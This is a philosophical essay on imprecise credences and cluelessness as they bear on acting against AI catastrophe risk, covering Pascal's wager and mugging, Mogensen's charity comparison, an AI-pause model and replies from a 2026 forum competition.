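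## When a range of probabilities defeats the argument from high stakes

The regulator with three utility functions could still prefer some policies to doing nothing, because all three functions ranked those policies higher. The same can happen with a range of probabilities. In the earlier choice between three options, the probability p of an AI catastrophe ran from 0.001 to 0.10 and the loss was 1,000 units. The strict measure was better than doing nothing at the top of that range and worse at the bottom. People who argue from high stakes will reply that 1,000 is much too small, since it leaves out future generations.

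### How large the loss has to be

Let the loss be L units instead. The strict measure costs 20 units and halves p, so it is better than doing nothing when

pL/2 > 20, or equivalently L > 40/p

For the strict measure to be better than doing nothing, L has to exceed 400 if p is 0.10 and 40,000 if p is 0.001. Doing nothing is therefore better at every probability in the range when L is below 400, and the strict measure is better at every probability when L is above 40,000. Between those values, the better option depends on the probability. Above 40,000, the strict measure is also better than the light one throughout the range, so both maximality and E-admissibility require it.

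If 1,000 units represents the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive, then 40,000 units represents 320 billion lives, or 32 centuries at 10 billion lives a century. A regulator who counts future lives equally and expects humanity to last that long if it avoids an AI catastrophe doesn't need to settle on a value of p. A hundredfold range is too narrow to block the argument, and extending it upwards to 0.9 would make no difference, because the threshold depends only on the lowest value.

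The calculation assumes that the loss from the measure stays at 20 as L grows. If the measure also reduced the value of every future life by 2%, for example by permanently slowing useful technology, that would add a loss of 0.02L. The measure would then be worth imposing only if p were above 0.04, however large L was.

### Ranges that no stakes can settle

Even with a fixed cost, no finite L produces agreement if the range includes zero, because at p = 0 the measure costs 20 units and prevents nothing.

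Removing zero from the range doesn't help if the range still contains every positive number up to 0.10. Whatever L is, some of those numbers are below 40/L. If the loss is a billion units, a probability of one in 100 million is low enough, because the measure would then prevent an expected loss of only 5 units. Agreement requires a floor, meaning a positive number that no probability in the set falls below.

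Agreement is also impossible if some functions in the set imply that the measure raises the risk, perhaps because strict rules drive developers to countries that have none. The table shows how much better or worse the measure is than doing nothing under four functions:

| Effect of the measure | L = 1,000 | L = 40,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 0.10 to 0.05 | +30 | +1,980 | +49,980 |
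| Risk falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 | −19.5 | 0 | +480 |
| Risk is zero and stays there | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Risk rises from 0.001 to 0.0015 | −20.5 | −40 | −520 |

A regulator whose set includes the function with zero risk can waste at most 20 units in expectation. But if the set includes the function on which the risk rises, larger stakes also increase the possible harm. The gap between the best and worst figures in the table grows from 50.5 units to 50,500. Learning that the future is even bigger than they thought therefore doesn't help this regulator choose.

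### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal gave the most famous argument from high stakes. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, a person either wagers for God, by believing or trying to believe, or wagers against. Wagering for God has infinite value if God exists, and every other outcome has finite value. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite value is infinite, so wagering for God has the higher expected value for anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability, however small. In the regulator's terms, 40/p is finite for every positive p, so an infinite L exceeds it.

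Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, pointed out that Pascal's conclusion is meant to hold for every probability function except those of strict atheists, who give God's existence a probability of zero. A set of these functions could represent one person's vague opinion. If that person's credence in God's existence ranges from 0 to some higher number, the set includes a strict atheist's function. Under that function the infinite reward contributes nothing, and the choice depends on whether a believer or an unbeliever has the better life in a world without God. If the unbeliever does, the best choice differs between functions in the set, and the wager fails.

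Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, agrees that the wager fails for a person whose range of credences includes zero, but argues that no rational person has such a range. If a credence is spread over the numbers strictly between 0 and 1/100, wagering for God has infinite expected value under every probability function in the set, so the wager succeeds. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, tests this under five decision rules: maximin, maximax, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance. All five require a person to wager for God, and not against, if the range has a positive lower end. If the range starts at zero, only maximax requires this regardless of how the finite outcomes compare.

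Rinard's result does not carry over to an AI catastrophe with a finite loss. The range from 0 to 1/100 excludes zero but includes probabilities arbitrarily close to it. An infinite reward has infinite expected value at every probability in that range, but the expected value of a finite reward can be arbitrarily small. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, observe that a large finite reward could replace Pascal's infinite one, because the wager is meant for finitely many people and one of them must have the lowest positive credence. A reward large enough for that person is large enough for everyone. But a credal set can contain infinitely many functions whose probabilities approach zero, so there may be no lowest probability and no finite reward large enough for every function in the set.

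### Can zero belong to the set?

Duncan (*Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, 2003) objects that a range starting at zero is dogmatic. Updating on evidence never raises a probability of zero, so the lower end would stay at zero whatever the evidence. Duncan is not a believer but could imagine being converted by a booming voice from above, followed by a proof of an unsolved mathematical conjecture written in the sky. A person whose lower probability is zero would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists.

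Rinard relies on the principle that every function should give a contingent proposition, one that could be either true or false, a higher probability than a contradiction, and so a probability above zero. Neiva finds this too strong if it applies at every stage of an inquiry, because someone who learns a contingent fact for certain has to give its denial, which is also contingent, a probability of zero. Hájek and Jackson add that a radium atom could decay at exactly noon, even though the probability of this is zero.

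These exceptions do not help a regulator who wants to include zero in the range of probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Nobody has learned for certain that there won't be one, and the prediction is not about a single instant. An AI catastrophe is also clearly contingent, whereas many philosophers think that God exists necessarily or not at all, which would put God's existence outside Rinard's principle.

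Excluding zero does not give the regulator's probabilities a positive lower bound, but comparisons can. Rinard's earlier argument about urns implies that someone who knows nothing about an urn's contents should not give extreme probabilities to drawing a green marble from it. Similarly, a regulator may be more confident that there will be an AI catastrophe than that a random draw from a million balls will produce the only red one. Every function must then give the catastrophe a probability above one in a million, and the strict measure is better under all of them once L reaches 40 million units. At 8 million lives per unit, that is 3.2 × 10¹⁴ lives, which is more than Earth would provide in a million years but far fewer than Bostrom's larger estimates.

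Even this floor applies only to the probability of the catastrophe. A probability function can assign the same positive probability to a measure preventing a catastrophe as to its causing one. The net change in the probability of catastrophe is then zero, but the charge of dogmatism has no force because the function still gives no contingent proposition a probability of zero.

Duncan's other reply is to use a decision rule that does not require every probability function in the range to agree. He imagines a choice between two free lottery tickets. The first pays $3,000 with a probability between 0 and 2/3, so its expected value is between $0 and $2,000. The second pays $5,997 with a probability between 1/3 and 1, so its expected value is between $1,999 and $5,997. The first ticket's expected value is a dollar higher on a function that gives it its best chance and the second its worst, but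 Duncan thinks the second is obviously the rational choice.

He recommends treating the choice among the functions as a decision in its own right. One rule for such decisions is minimax regret, under which people choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Under this rule, a person whose range starts at zero should wager for God, since wagering against could fall short by an infinite amount. For the regulator, if p could be anything from 0 to 0.10, the strict measure can fall short of doing nothing by up to 20 units, and doing nothing can fall short of the strict measure by up to 0.05L − 20. The rule therefore favours the strict measure once L passes 800. So a range that includes zero blocks the argument only for those who require every function to agree.

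### Pascal's mugging

According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a version of Pascal's wager without infinite values, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, or 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

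Suppose Pascal's credence is imprecise and ranges from one in 10²⁰ to one in 10¹⁶. The offer is then worth between a hundredth of a day and 100 days, and maximality permits him to keep the wallet. But if the mugger multiplies the offer by a thousand, it is worth 10 days even at the lowest probability in the range. If the range has a fixed lower bound above zero, imprecision only increases the amount the mugger must offer.

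Pascal is safe from higher offers if his lowest credence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. This is plausible, because a promise of 10²¹ days is harder to believe than a promise of 10¹⁸. But a precise credence that fell in the same way would also protect him, so this defence doesn't require imprecision.

Imprecise credences do more to block the mugger's argument when Pascal considers what else might happen. Hájek and Jackson mention a reply on which, for each mugger who rewards people for handing over their wallets, there could be another who rewards them for refusing. If Pascal has precise credences, the two possibilities must cancel exactly, or the slightest difference in their probabilities, multiplied by the reward, determines what he should do. If he instead has a set of probability functions that differ on which possibility is likelier, raising the reward only widens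 the gap between the expected values they assign to paying. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. It would be very hard to show that buying the pint makes extinction less likely under every reasonable probability function.

Enormous stakes alone do not make the case for AI safety a Pascal's mugging. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI. They note that cyclists wear helmets on 35-mile rides, where the risk of death is about one in a million. A $10,000 donor's proportional share of the chance is one in ten billion, which is smaller than the chances people ordinarily act on. Someone who distrusts tiny probabilities, even precise ones, might therefore accept the argument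 for a government and reject it for a single donor.

### The level of risk and the change in it

If L is 100,000, doing nothing has an expected loss of between 100 and 10,000 units, and imposing the strict measure has an expected loss of between 70 and 5,020. These ranges overlap, but both losses depend on the same p, and at every p in the range the measure is better, by between 30 and 4,980 units. Uncertainty about the level of risk therefore doesn't change which option is better here.

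Imprecision about the total risk can matter even less when a measure does not reduce all risks in proportion. Suppose a security rule costs 20 units and prevents the theft of one dangerous AI system. Without the rule, the theft has a 0.002 probability of causing a catastrophe, independently of every other route to one. The other routes have a combined probability between 0 and 0.3. Preventing the theft helps only if none of them leads to a catastrophe, so the rule lowers the total risk by between 0.0014 and 0.002. With L at 40,000, its net benefit is between 36 and 60 units, so the regulator can support it without knowing whether the total risk is 0.2% or 30%.

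A regulator who knew that the risk was exactly 10% would still not know whether to take an action that might lower it to 9% or raise it to 11%. Even precise forecasts of the chance of an AI catastrophe do not settle which effect the action would have.

The distinction matters for ambiguity aversion too. Greaves and MacAskill separate aversion to ambiguity about how the world will go from aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes. With L at 100,000, the strict measure narrows the range of expected losses for the world from 9,900 units to 4,950, whereas doing nothing is certain to make no difference. Greaves and MacAskill think that ambiguity aversion is irrational, but that an altruist who has it should be averse to ambiguity about the world. An altruist who prefers doing nothing in this example would be accepting worse prospects for everyone else in order to be certain of their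 own contribution.

### Could safety work do negligible good?

Whether real stakes are high enough depends on the smallest reduction in risk that a reasonable probability function allows. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this reduction is not very small. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of the cases in which one would otherwise occur, which gives the one in 100,000 reduction. On their most cautious estimate of the future, 10¹⁴ lives, each $100 spent this way saves 100 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 if spent on bed nets.

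They say that reversing the comparison would require combining that cautious estimate with something like a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and the assumption that $1 billion would avert only 0.001% of that risk. Each $100 would then save an expected 0.001 lives. They consider these credences unreasonable. They also claim that no reasonable credal set even contains a probability function with this result, but concede that this is "less clear" than the claim about precise credences.

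The concession is important because imprecise credences require a much stronger defense of the argument. A defender who assumes precise credences has to show that very pessimistic numbers are not the best estimate, but if credences are imprecise, the defender has to show that these numbers do not belong in the set at all. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, $1 billion has to lower the risk by more than one in 400 million under every probability function in the set to do better than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of one in 100,000 is 4,000 times larger, so even much more pessimistic estimates would favor reducing the risk. If only people now alive count, bed nets do better even on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, because a one in 100,000 reduction would save 80,000 people in expectation, while $1 billion of bed nets would save 250,000.

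Greaves and MacAskill also say it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is a good answer to someone who is confident that the two are equally likely, but a regulator with imprecise credences doesn't have to make that claim. If backfiring would be as bad as success would be good, a single reasonable probability function on which backfiring is at least as likely as success is enough to keep the regulator's functions from all favoring the work, however high the stakes.

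Greaves and MacAskill's thesis requires only one good option out of all those available to society. This can hold under every probability function in a credal set even if no single option beats bed nets under all of them. Suppose that under one function a treaty saves 10 million lives and campaigning against it causes 10 million deaths, and that under another these results are reversed. Bed nets for the same money save 250,000 lives under both. Each function then implies that some option does far more good than bed nets, but the two functions favor opposite options. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that it is complicated to say what their thesis means for someone with a credal set. A funder has to choose a particular option, so it isn't enough that some option or other beats bed nets under each function.

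### Thorstad on nontrivial probabilities

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, criticises a common defence of large estimates of what is at stake. Critics had asked for evidence for the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Without such a fall, humanity would probably not last long enough to have a vast future. Thorstad says defenders reply, without supplying the evidence, that the hypothesis deserves some nontrivial probability and that this is enough. He quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who writes that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

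Thorstad objects that anyone can name hypotheses with enormous stakes. On his "time of carols" hypothesis, all future people will be prisoners forced to listen to Christmas carols without end. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless strong claims about the far future are incompatible with one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support the largest estimates combine several claims: that existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, that it will fall ten-thousandfold or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay that low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad sees no reason to start from a probability of 1% for all these claims together.

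He also argues that defenders cannot keep making the move. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that $100 spent on safety work saves 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as bed nets save. If two further assumptions behind that estimate each had only a 1% probability of being true, it would fall to 0.01 lives, fewer than bed nets save. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, safety work would still beat bed nets after six such reductions, but not after seven.

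A defender of the argument can always name a larger future. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad also quotes, suggests that even a one in a trillion chance of something like 2 to the power of a quadrillion happy minds would overwhelm the other estimates. This resembles the mugger's second offer and can be answered in a similar way. Nobody has evidence that rules out a probability below one in a trillion for such a future, so a credal set can include functions that give it a probability low enough to offset its size.

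In the comments, Yetter-Chappell replies that he was explaining how expected value works and that the 1% was only an illustration. He had criticised Thorstad for assuming that he could dismiss the hypothesis by showing that the case for it is "inconclusive". He also thinks that the carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils, and that his original argument made an exception for cases where an opposite possibility cancels the high stakes.

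Yetter-Chappell is right that someone whose credence in the hypothesis is exactly 1% cannot ignore a vast future on the ground that it probably won't happen. But if a person's credences range from one in a trillion to 1%, high stakes under the credence functions that assign 1% don't establish high stakes under the others. For all the functions to agree, a defender of the argument needs either evidence against the lowest credences or stakes large enough to outweigh even those low probabilities.

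## When it is unclear whether an action helps or harms

Larger stakes cannot settle a choice if an action lowers the risk of catastrophe under some reasonable probability functions and raises it under others. Philosophers call it cluelessness when this problem extends to all of an action's possible consequences, so that a person has no grounds to judge them better than, worse than or equal to those of the alternative overall. If people are clueless about work on AI safety, they cannot tell whether its expected value is positive or negative, let alone its exact size.

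### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau, said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen (2019) retells the story in *Maximal cluelessness* to show that a good deed can have terrible long-run consequences.

Any rescued child might grow up to be a tyrant, but that is no reason to let children drown. We have no reason to think an unknown child is more likely to become a tyrant than a benefactor. If each outcome has probability q, and the harm and the benefit are both of size V, together they add qV − qV = 0 to the rescue's expected value, which leaves the value of saving the child.

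In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted this answer for cases of "simple cluelessness", where the evidence is symmetrical. It fails in cases of "complex cluelessness", where a person has specific reasons to expect one action to have better indirect effects, different reasons to expect it to have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets are such a case, because saving children directly increases the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. According to Mogensen, many studies find that the fall in births offsets the lives saved, while others find that it offsets only some of them. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since it might produce more inventions but also put more strain on the natural world.

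Each of these claims has its own evidence, so they may not balance. A tyrant and a benefactor are symmetrical, like the two sides of a coin from the bag in which every bias has a matching opposite. The effects of bed nets are more like Elga's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish, which has no symmetry we could use to derive a probability.

### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen uses this difference to challenge a comparison that most effective altruists consider easy, between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to children with critical illnesses. In 2013 Miles Scott, a boy who had completed treatment for leukaemia, got to spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The day cost the city about $105,000, which private donors covered. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and GiveWell, which evaluates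 charities, estimated in 2018 that this saved a young child's life for slightly under $4,500 on average. At that rate, $105,000 would save about 23 children.

Mogensen's argument that a donor need not prefer the bed nets runs as follows:

1. Under every reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is thin and conflicting.
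3. The donor's credal set should therefore include at least one function under which the donation to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
4. By maximality, the donor should prefer the bed nets only if they have the higher expected value under every function.
5. So a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bed nets.

The donor need not prefer Make-A-Wish either, since other functions favour the nets.

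Mogensen concedes that step 3 has no proof, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how wide a credal set should be. The step rests on an intuition, and Mogensen puts the burden of proof on those who reject it. Some arithmetic supports the intuition. No study of bed nets could rule out an increase of one in 10¹⁴ in the probability of extinction. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, an increase of that size means 100 fewer lives in expectation, more than four times the number of children saved.

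The result is less secure when the donor has other options. If the nets are worse under some function because they increase the population, family planning might do better than either charity under that function. If there is always such an alternative, Make-A-Wish is never the best option, so E-admissibility excludes it, although maximality may still permit it. Mogensen also doubts that family planning is free of unclear side effects.

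Mogensen does not recommend Make-A-Wish and is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but knows of no decision theory that supports those rankings, takes the long-run future seriously, and does not understate the uncertainty. Work on AI risk aims directly at the long-run future, but it does not obviously avoid this problem, because Mogensen sees little evidence that such efforts achieve their aims.

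### A pause in AI development

The person in DiGiovanni's example could not say whether working towards an AI pause would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. This person faces complex cluelessness. The reasons on the two sides concern different things, such as how fast safety research progresses and which developers would keep going.

A simple model shows how the sign can depend on one uncertain quantity. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 10%. If all the leading developers observe a pause, safety research catches up and the risk falls to 6%. If only the careful ones do, the others take the lead and the risk rises to 13%. Let q be the probability that all of them observe it. The expected change in the risk, in percentage points, is

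−4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 7q

The pause lowers the risk if q is above 3/7, or about 0.43. For someone whose credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, the pause could do anything from raising the risk by 0.9 percentage points to lowering it by 1.2. Among the 8 billion people now alive, that is between 72 million more expected deaths and 96 million fewer. Counting future generations multiplies both figures.

If this model were complete, the person would know to investigate whether governments could verify a pause. That is a hard political question, but evidence can help answer it, and an agreement with good inspections might raise the whole range of q above 0.43. DiGiovanni's deeper worry is that the model is never complete. Early warnings about the dangers of AI seemed clearly beneficial, but they may have helped inspire people to found companies that now compete to build it. Someone who gave those warnings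 could have estimated every effect they had thought of and still been wrong about whether the warnings did more good than harm.

### The argument from unawareness

Unawareness means failing to conceive of some relevant possibilities, or conceiving of them only coarsely. For example, the coarse description "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both futures in which the AI fills the galaxy with happy minds and futures in which it fills the galaxy with nothing of value. A person who cannot say how likely each of these is, given a takeover, cannot assign a takeover an exact expected value.

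DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the resulting argument with three premises. They concern preferences that rest on an impartial comparison of all an action's consequences:

1. The normative premise is that such a preference for A over B is justified only if the person can expect, in a broad sense, that an idealised version of themselves would give A the higher expected value. That idealised self could add up all the possible consequences. It is not enough for A to seem good by some rule of thumb.
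2. The conceptual premise is that if the person understands the consequences too coarsely, they have no grounds to expect their idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. They should then neither assign exact expected values nor force a best guess.
3. The empirical premise is that people's understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any action to another. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since a person can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate and can act on them. Credal sets are a convenient way to model the argument, but it doesn't depend on them.

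The empirical premise is the most ambitious, because it covers every pair of actions. DiGiovanni supports it partly with a thought experiment from Greaves and MacAskill about people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever thinking of promoting science. DiGiovanni also argues that the possibilities people have thought of are a biased sample, since people notice the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss, and nobody knows the overall direction of the bias.

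Critics of the normative premise object that it sets too high a standard. An entrant in a 2026 essay competition on the argument compared the premise to telling a weak chess player that no move is justified without a reason to think a grandmaster would choose it. The entrant thought "this move defends my king" was reason enough. But defending the king is a good reason because people have learned from millions of games that it tends to help. DiGiovanni asks what comparable evidence links a rule of thumb to an action's total consequences, which nobody has observed.

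Hare's cases of opaque sweetening suggest another objection, that people need not always defer to a better-informed self. But DiGiovanni's idealised self has the same evidence as the actual person and is only better at reasoning. Hare's cases do not show that a person may ignore what they would conclude if they reasoned better about the same evidence.

### A worked valuation

DiGiovanni illustrates the empirical premise with research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they have dangerous goals. The model has four possible outcomes for the future. For each one, the estimated change in its probability due to the research is multiplied by the outcome's value. The table shows recalculated results for two of the cases, which differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans, 2.0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

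| Who or what shapes the future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution, first case | Contribution, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

So research that cuts the probability of a rogue AI takeover by two percentage points is good in the first case and bad in the second. DiGiovanni calls the inputs "wild guesses" and does not offer either total as an estimate, but claims that both sets of inputs are reasonable and that any weighting of them would be arbitrary.

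The total is negative even when a future run by benevolent humans is worth 1.0, and turns positive only above 1.42. The result therefore doesn't depend on the value of 0.2, which looks extreme because it makes that future less than a third as good as one run by rogue AI. The total is negative because the research removes two percentage points of probability from the rogue AI outcome, which is worth 0.7, and only half of that goes to benevolent humans. Nearly all the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing.

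The reversal of sign therefore depends mainly on the assumption that a future run by rogue AI is worth 0.7. If it were worth 0, like the rest of the "anything else" category, the totals would be +0.0198 and +0.0018, and the research would be good in both cases. Someone who is confident that rogue AI would create little of value can therefore reject the reversal. They would still face other cases in DiGiovanni's model, including one where the rogue AI future is worth 0 and the research is harmful because it makes a better outcome less likely.

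### Do the unknown effects cancel?

Many of the replies to DiGiovanni come from the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), held in August. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that the associated competition drew 76 essays and did not significantly change the judges' minds. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, had all written about cluelessness, so the fact that they were largely unpersuaded is weak evidence that the replies fail.

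A natural reply is that people should disregard unknown effects, as they disregard the chance of rescuing a future tyrant. MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, holds that the chance of unforeseeable harm cancels against the chance of doing even more good than expected, leaving only the effects people can estimate. MacAskill was discussing changes in who will be born over thousands of years, and the reply seems right about those changes.

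DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way the unknown effects point is different from having evidence that they balance exactly. Learning of a new effect should also change what a person expects of the others. For example, someone who learns that warnings about AI helped to inspire AI companies has some reason to suspect that other kinds of advocacy backfire too. A commenter, Robi Rahman, took this as good news, because if the evidence shows which way the estimates are biased, people can correct them and act. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, and that their net effect is unclear.

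Suppose a safety project's foreseeable effects save 1,000 more lives than bed nets, while its unforeseen effects are worth anything from −5,000 to +5,000 lives. The project's total advantage over bed nets then ranges from −4,000 to +6,000 lives. Anyone who says that the unforeseen effects cancel out is replacing their range with its midpoint, which needs the same kind of defence as any other way of averaging a credal set.

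Michael Dickens, who entered the competition, defends cancelling with a thought experiment. Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks which is heavier. She is right-handed, which might make the right pile heavier, but she reads from left to right, which might make the left pile heavier. Dickens thinks it is reasonable to expect the piles to balance. If Alice then takes out an object and it is a pebble from the left pile, Dickens counts this as slight evidence that the left pile is heavier, because a random draw is more likely to come from a heavier pile.

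A commenter objected that the draw may be better evidence than the earlier guesses, so it could decide the matter even if those guesses did not cancel out. A fairer test would be a weak wind that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. If the earlier considerations really cancel out, that small change should decide the bet. This is harmless when a person has to bet anyway and both bets cost the same. It is much harder to defend giving up 1,000 lives that bed nets would save on the basis of an equally weak consideration.

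### Nuclear war

Yetter-Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, argues that people should be more confident that the conclusion of the argument for cluelessness is false than that all its premises are true. For instance, starting a nuclear war is surely worse in prospect than not starting one, including on impartial grounds. Someone who is 80% confident in each of three independent premises should be only about 51% confident in all three. If they are also more than 49% confident that the conclusion is false, and the argument is valid, they have to revise at least one of these judgments.

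DiGiovanni replies to such arguments that people cannot directly perceive which action has better total consequences. They have to work it out from the consequences, which are too complex for an intuition about the result to carry much weight. A commenter on Yetter-Chappell's post imagined an opponent who judges nuclear war to be good because the survivors might build a more peaceful civilisation, or because the war might leave this part of space for kinder aliens to settle. The commenter argued that people can trust their judgement that jumping off a cliff is dangerous, because evolution removed those who thought otherwise, but that nothing has selected for correct judgements about the whole future of the universe.

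Yetter-Chappell replies that no neutral procedure settles such disputes, and that a sceptic can also ask why anyone should trust past experience over its opposite. At some point people have to judge which claims are more credible. This is fair, and the case against nuclear war does seem stronger than the imagined opponent's case. But the intuition is less secure than it looks, because nuclear war would also be a monstrous wrong to the people it killed, and it is hard to ignore that when judging only the total consequences.

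Even if the intuition is sound, it shows only that some pairs of actions are comparable. That refutes DiGiovanni's conclusion, which covers every pair, but it does not help someone decide whether to work towards an AI pause. Hardly anyone finds the total consequences of a pause obviously good, in the way that those of nuclear war seem obviously bad.

Yetter-Chappell has a more general principle that might help, which is that actions that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run, although there are exceptions. This would create a presumption in favour of saving lives and making people more capable. The commenter answered that this is just another consideration to weigh, and pointed to farmed animals, whose numbers may grow when more people survive and prosper. The principle is also hard to apply to a pause, because people dispute how a pause would affect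 the risk in the short run.

Yetter-Chappell also objects that cluelessness rules out reaching a reasonable judgement, however carefully people investigate. But in an exchange with a reader in August 2026, DiGiovanni wrote that people are probably clueless about every pair of actions at present, and that much better evidence and theories could plausibly change this for some pairs.

### Crossing the road and eating a sandwich

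If the argument worked, it might also apply to choices that nobody finds puzzling. In a 2019 comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a reader called Halstead wrote that similar arguments seem to apply to self-interested decisions, but that he would still not be "wandering blindly into the road" outside his hotel. Dickens makes the same point with the example of sandwiches. Unawareness concerns what a person has left out of their picture of the world, so they cannot check that it is small for decisions about lunch and large for decisions about the far future.

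DiGiovanni accepts that unawareness affects every decision but replies that it comes in degrees. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Comparing eating a sandwich with going hungry doesn't depend on such choices, because people understand roughly how food works and have long experience with eating. Nobody has similar experience with actions meant to improve the whole future.

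This answer works well for sandwiches. Dickens is right that past meals don't prove anything about the next one, but anyone who distrusts that inference would have to distrust all learning from experience. DiGiovanni has more trouble with intermediate cases, such as choosing a career or passing a constitution, where the effects last for decades and surprises are common. If people can sometimes compare the options in those cases, it is unclear why they could never do so when the effects last longer. But the lack of a sharp boundary between everyday decisions and those with very long-term effects doesn't make the two alike.

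### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding, one of the competition's winners, criticizes maximality, as Mogensen and Thorstad did, because a single function can prevent one action from counting as better than another. Vinding proposes that one action can be better than another to some degree. In one version, the degree is the difference between the midpoints of the actions' ranges of expected value, divided by half the sum of the ranges' widths. An action worth between −1 and 100, compared with doing nothing, scores 49.5/50.5, or about 0.98 out of 1.

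In the model of the AI pause, the benefit ran from −0.9 to +1.2 percentage points. Dividing the midpoint of that range, 0.15, by half its width, 1.05, gives the pause a score of 0.14, a slight advantage over doing nothing. But if the lowest value of q were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the benefit would run from −1.25 to +1.2, and the score would be −0.02. In the comments that Aldred published, one judge worries that the edges of real credal sets are too fuzzy to give even a rough score. The pause example supports this worry for cases where the possible harm and benefit are close in size. Small changes to the edges would barely affect the score for the range from −1 to 100, so the method still helps when one end of the range is much farther from zero than the other.

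The use of midpoints has another flaw. Take two actions, A and B, and an unrelated event Z that will happen whichever is chosen. The table gives their expected values under four functions:

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

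Including Z shifts the higher midpoint from A to B, even though Z adds the same amount to both actions under each function. Vinding, who supplied the example in reply to a comment from Clifton, suggests that this may be acceptable because the rule is meant to assess total outcomes. That is hard to accept when the choice does not affect Z. Whether to support an AI pause should not depend on the value of events in a distant galaxy that the pause cannot affect. Comparing the midpoints of the differences between A and B would avoid this problem, but that rule can produce circular rankings.

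Vinding tentatively recommends research that improves the estimates, and building up money and skilled people for later use. DiGiovanni doubts that this avoids the difficulty, because those activities also have large, unpredictable side effects. For example, money and talent gathered to make AI safer might speed up its development.

Thornley, another entrant, shows that DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong even for someone who accepts maximality. Thornley uses the result that, under standard assumptions, if an option is best under none of the functions, some lottery over the other options beats it under all of them. The regulator's coin toss, which beat the light measure at every probability, is an example of such a lottery.

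Thornley thinks many real actions have this defect. It is hard to see how reflection could show that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. If it could not, some other plan is probably better, although the donor may have no idea which. But a commenter pointed out that the three gifts might be equally good, in which case the $5 gift could still be tied for best.

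Thornley's result narrows the options but doesn't settle the most important choices. A judge gave the example of a person at a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be best under one function and terrible under another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause, and Thornley's rule permits either choice.

### Setting the unclear effects aside

Another response is to keep the credal set but base decisions only on the effects whose direction is clear. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé (2025) develop this idea in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They divide the world into units that can be better or worse off, such as individual people, and offer two ways to decide which units count.

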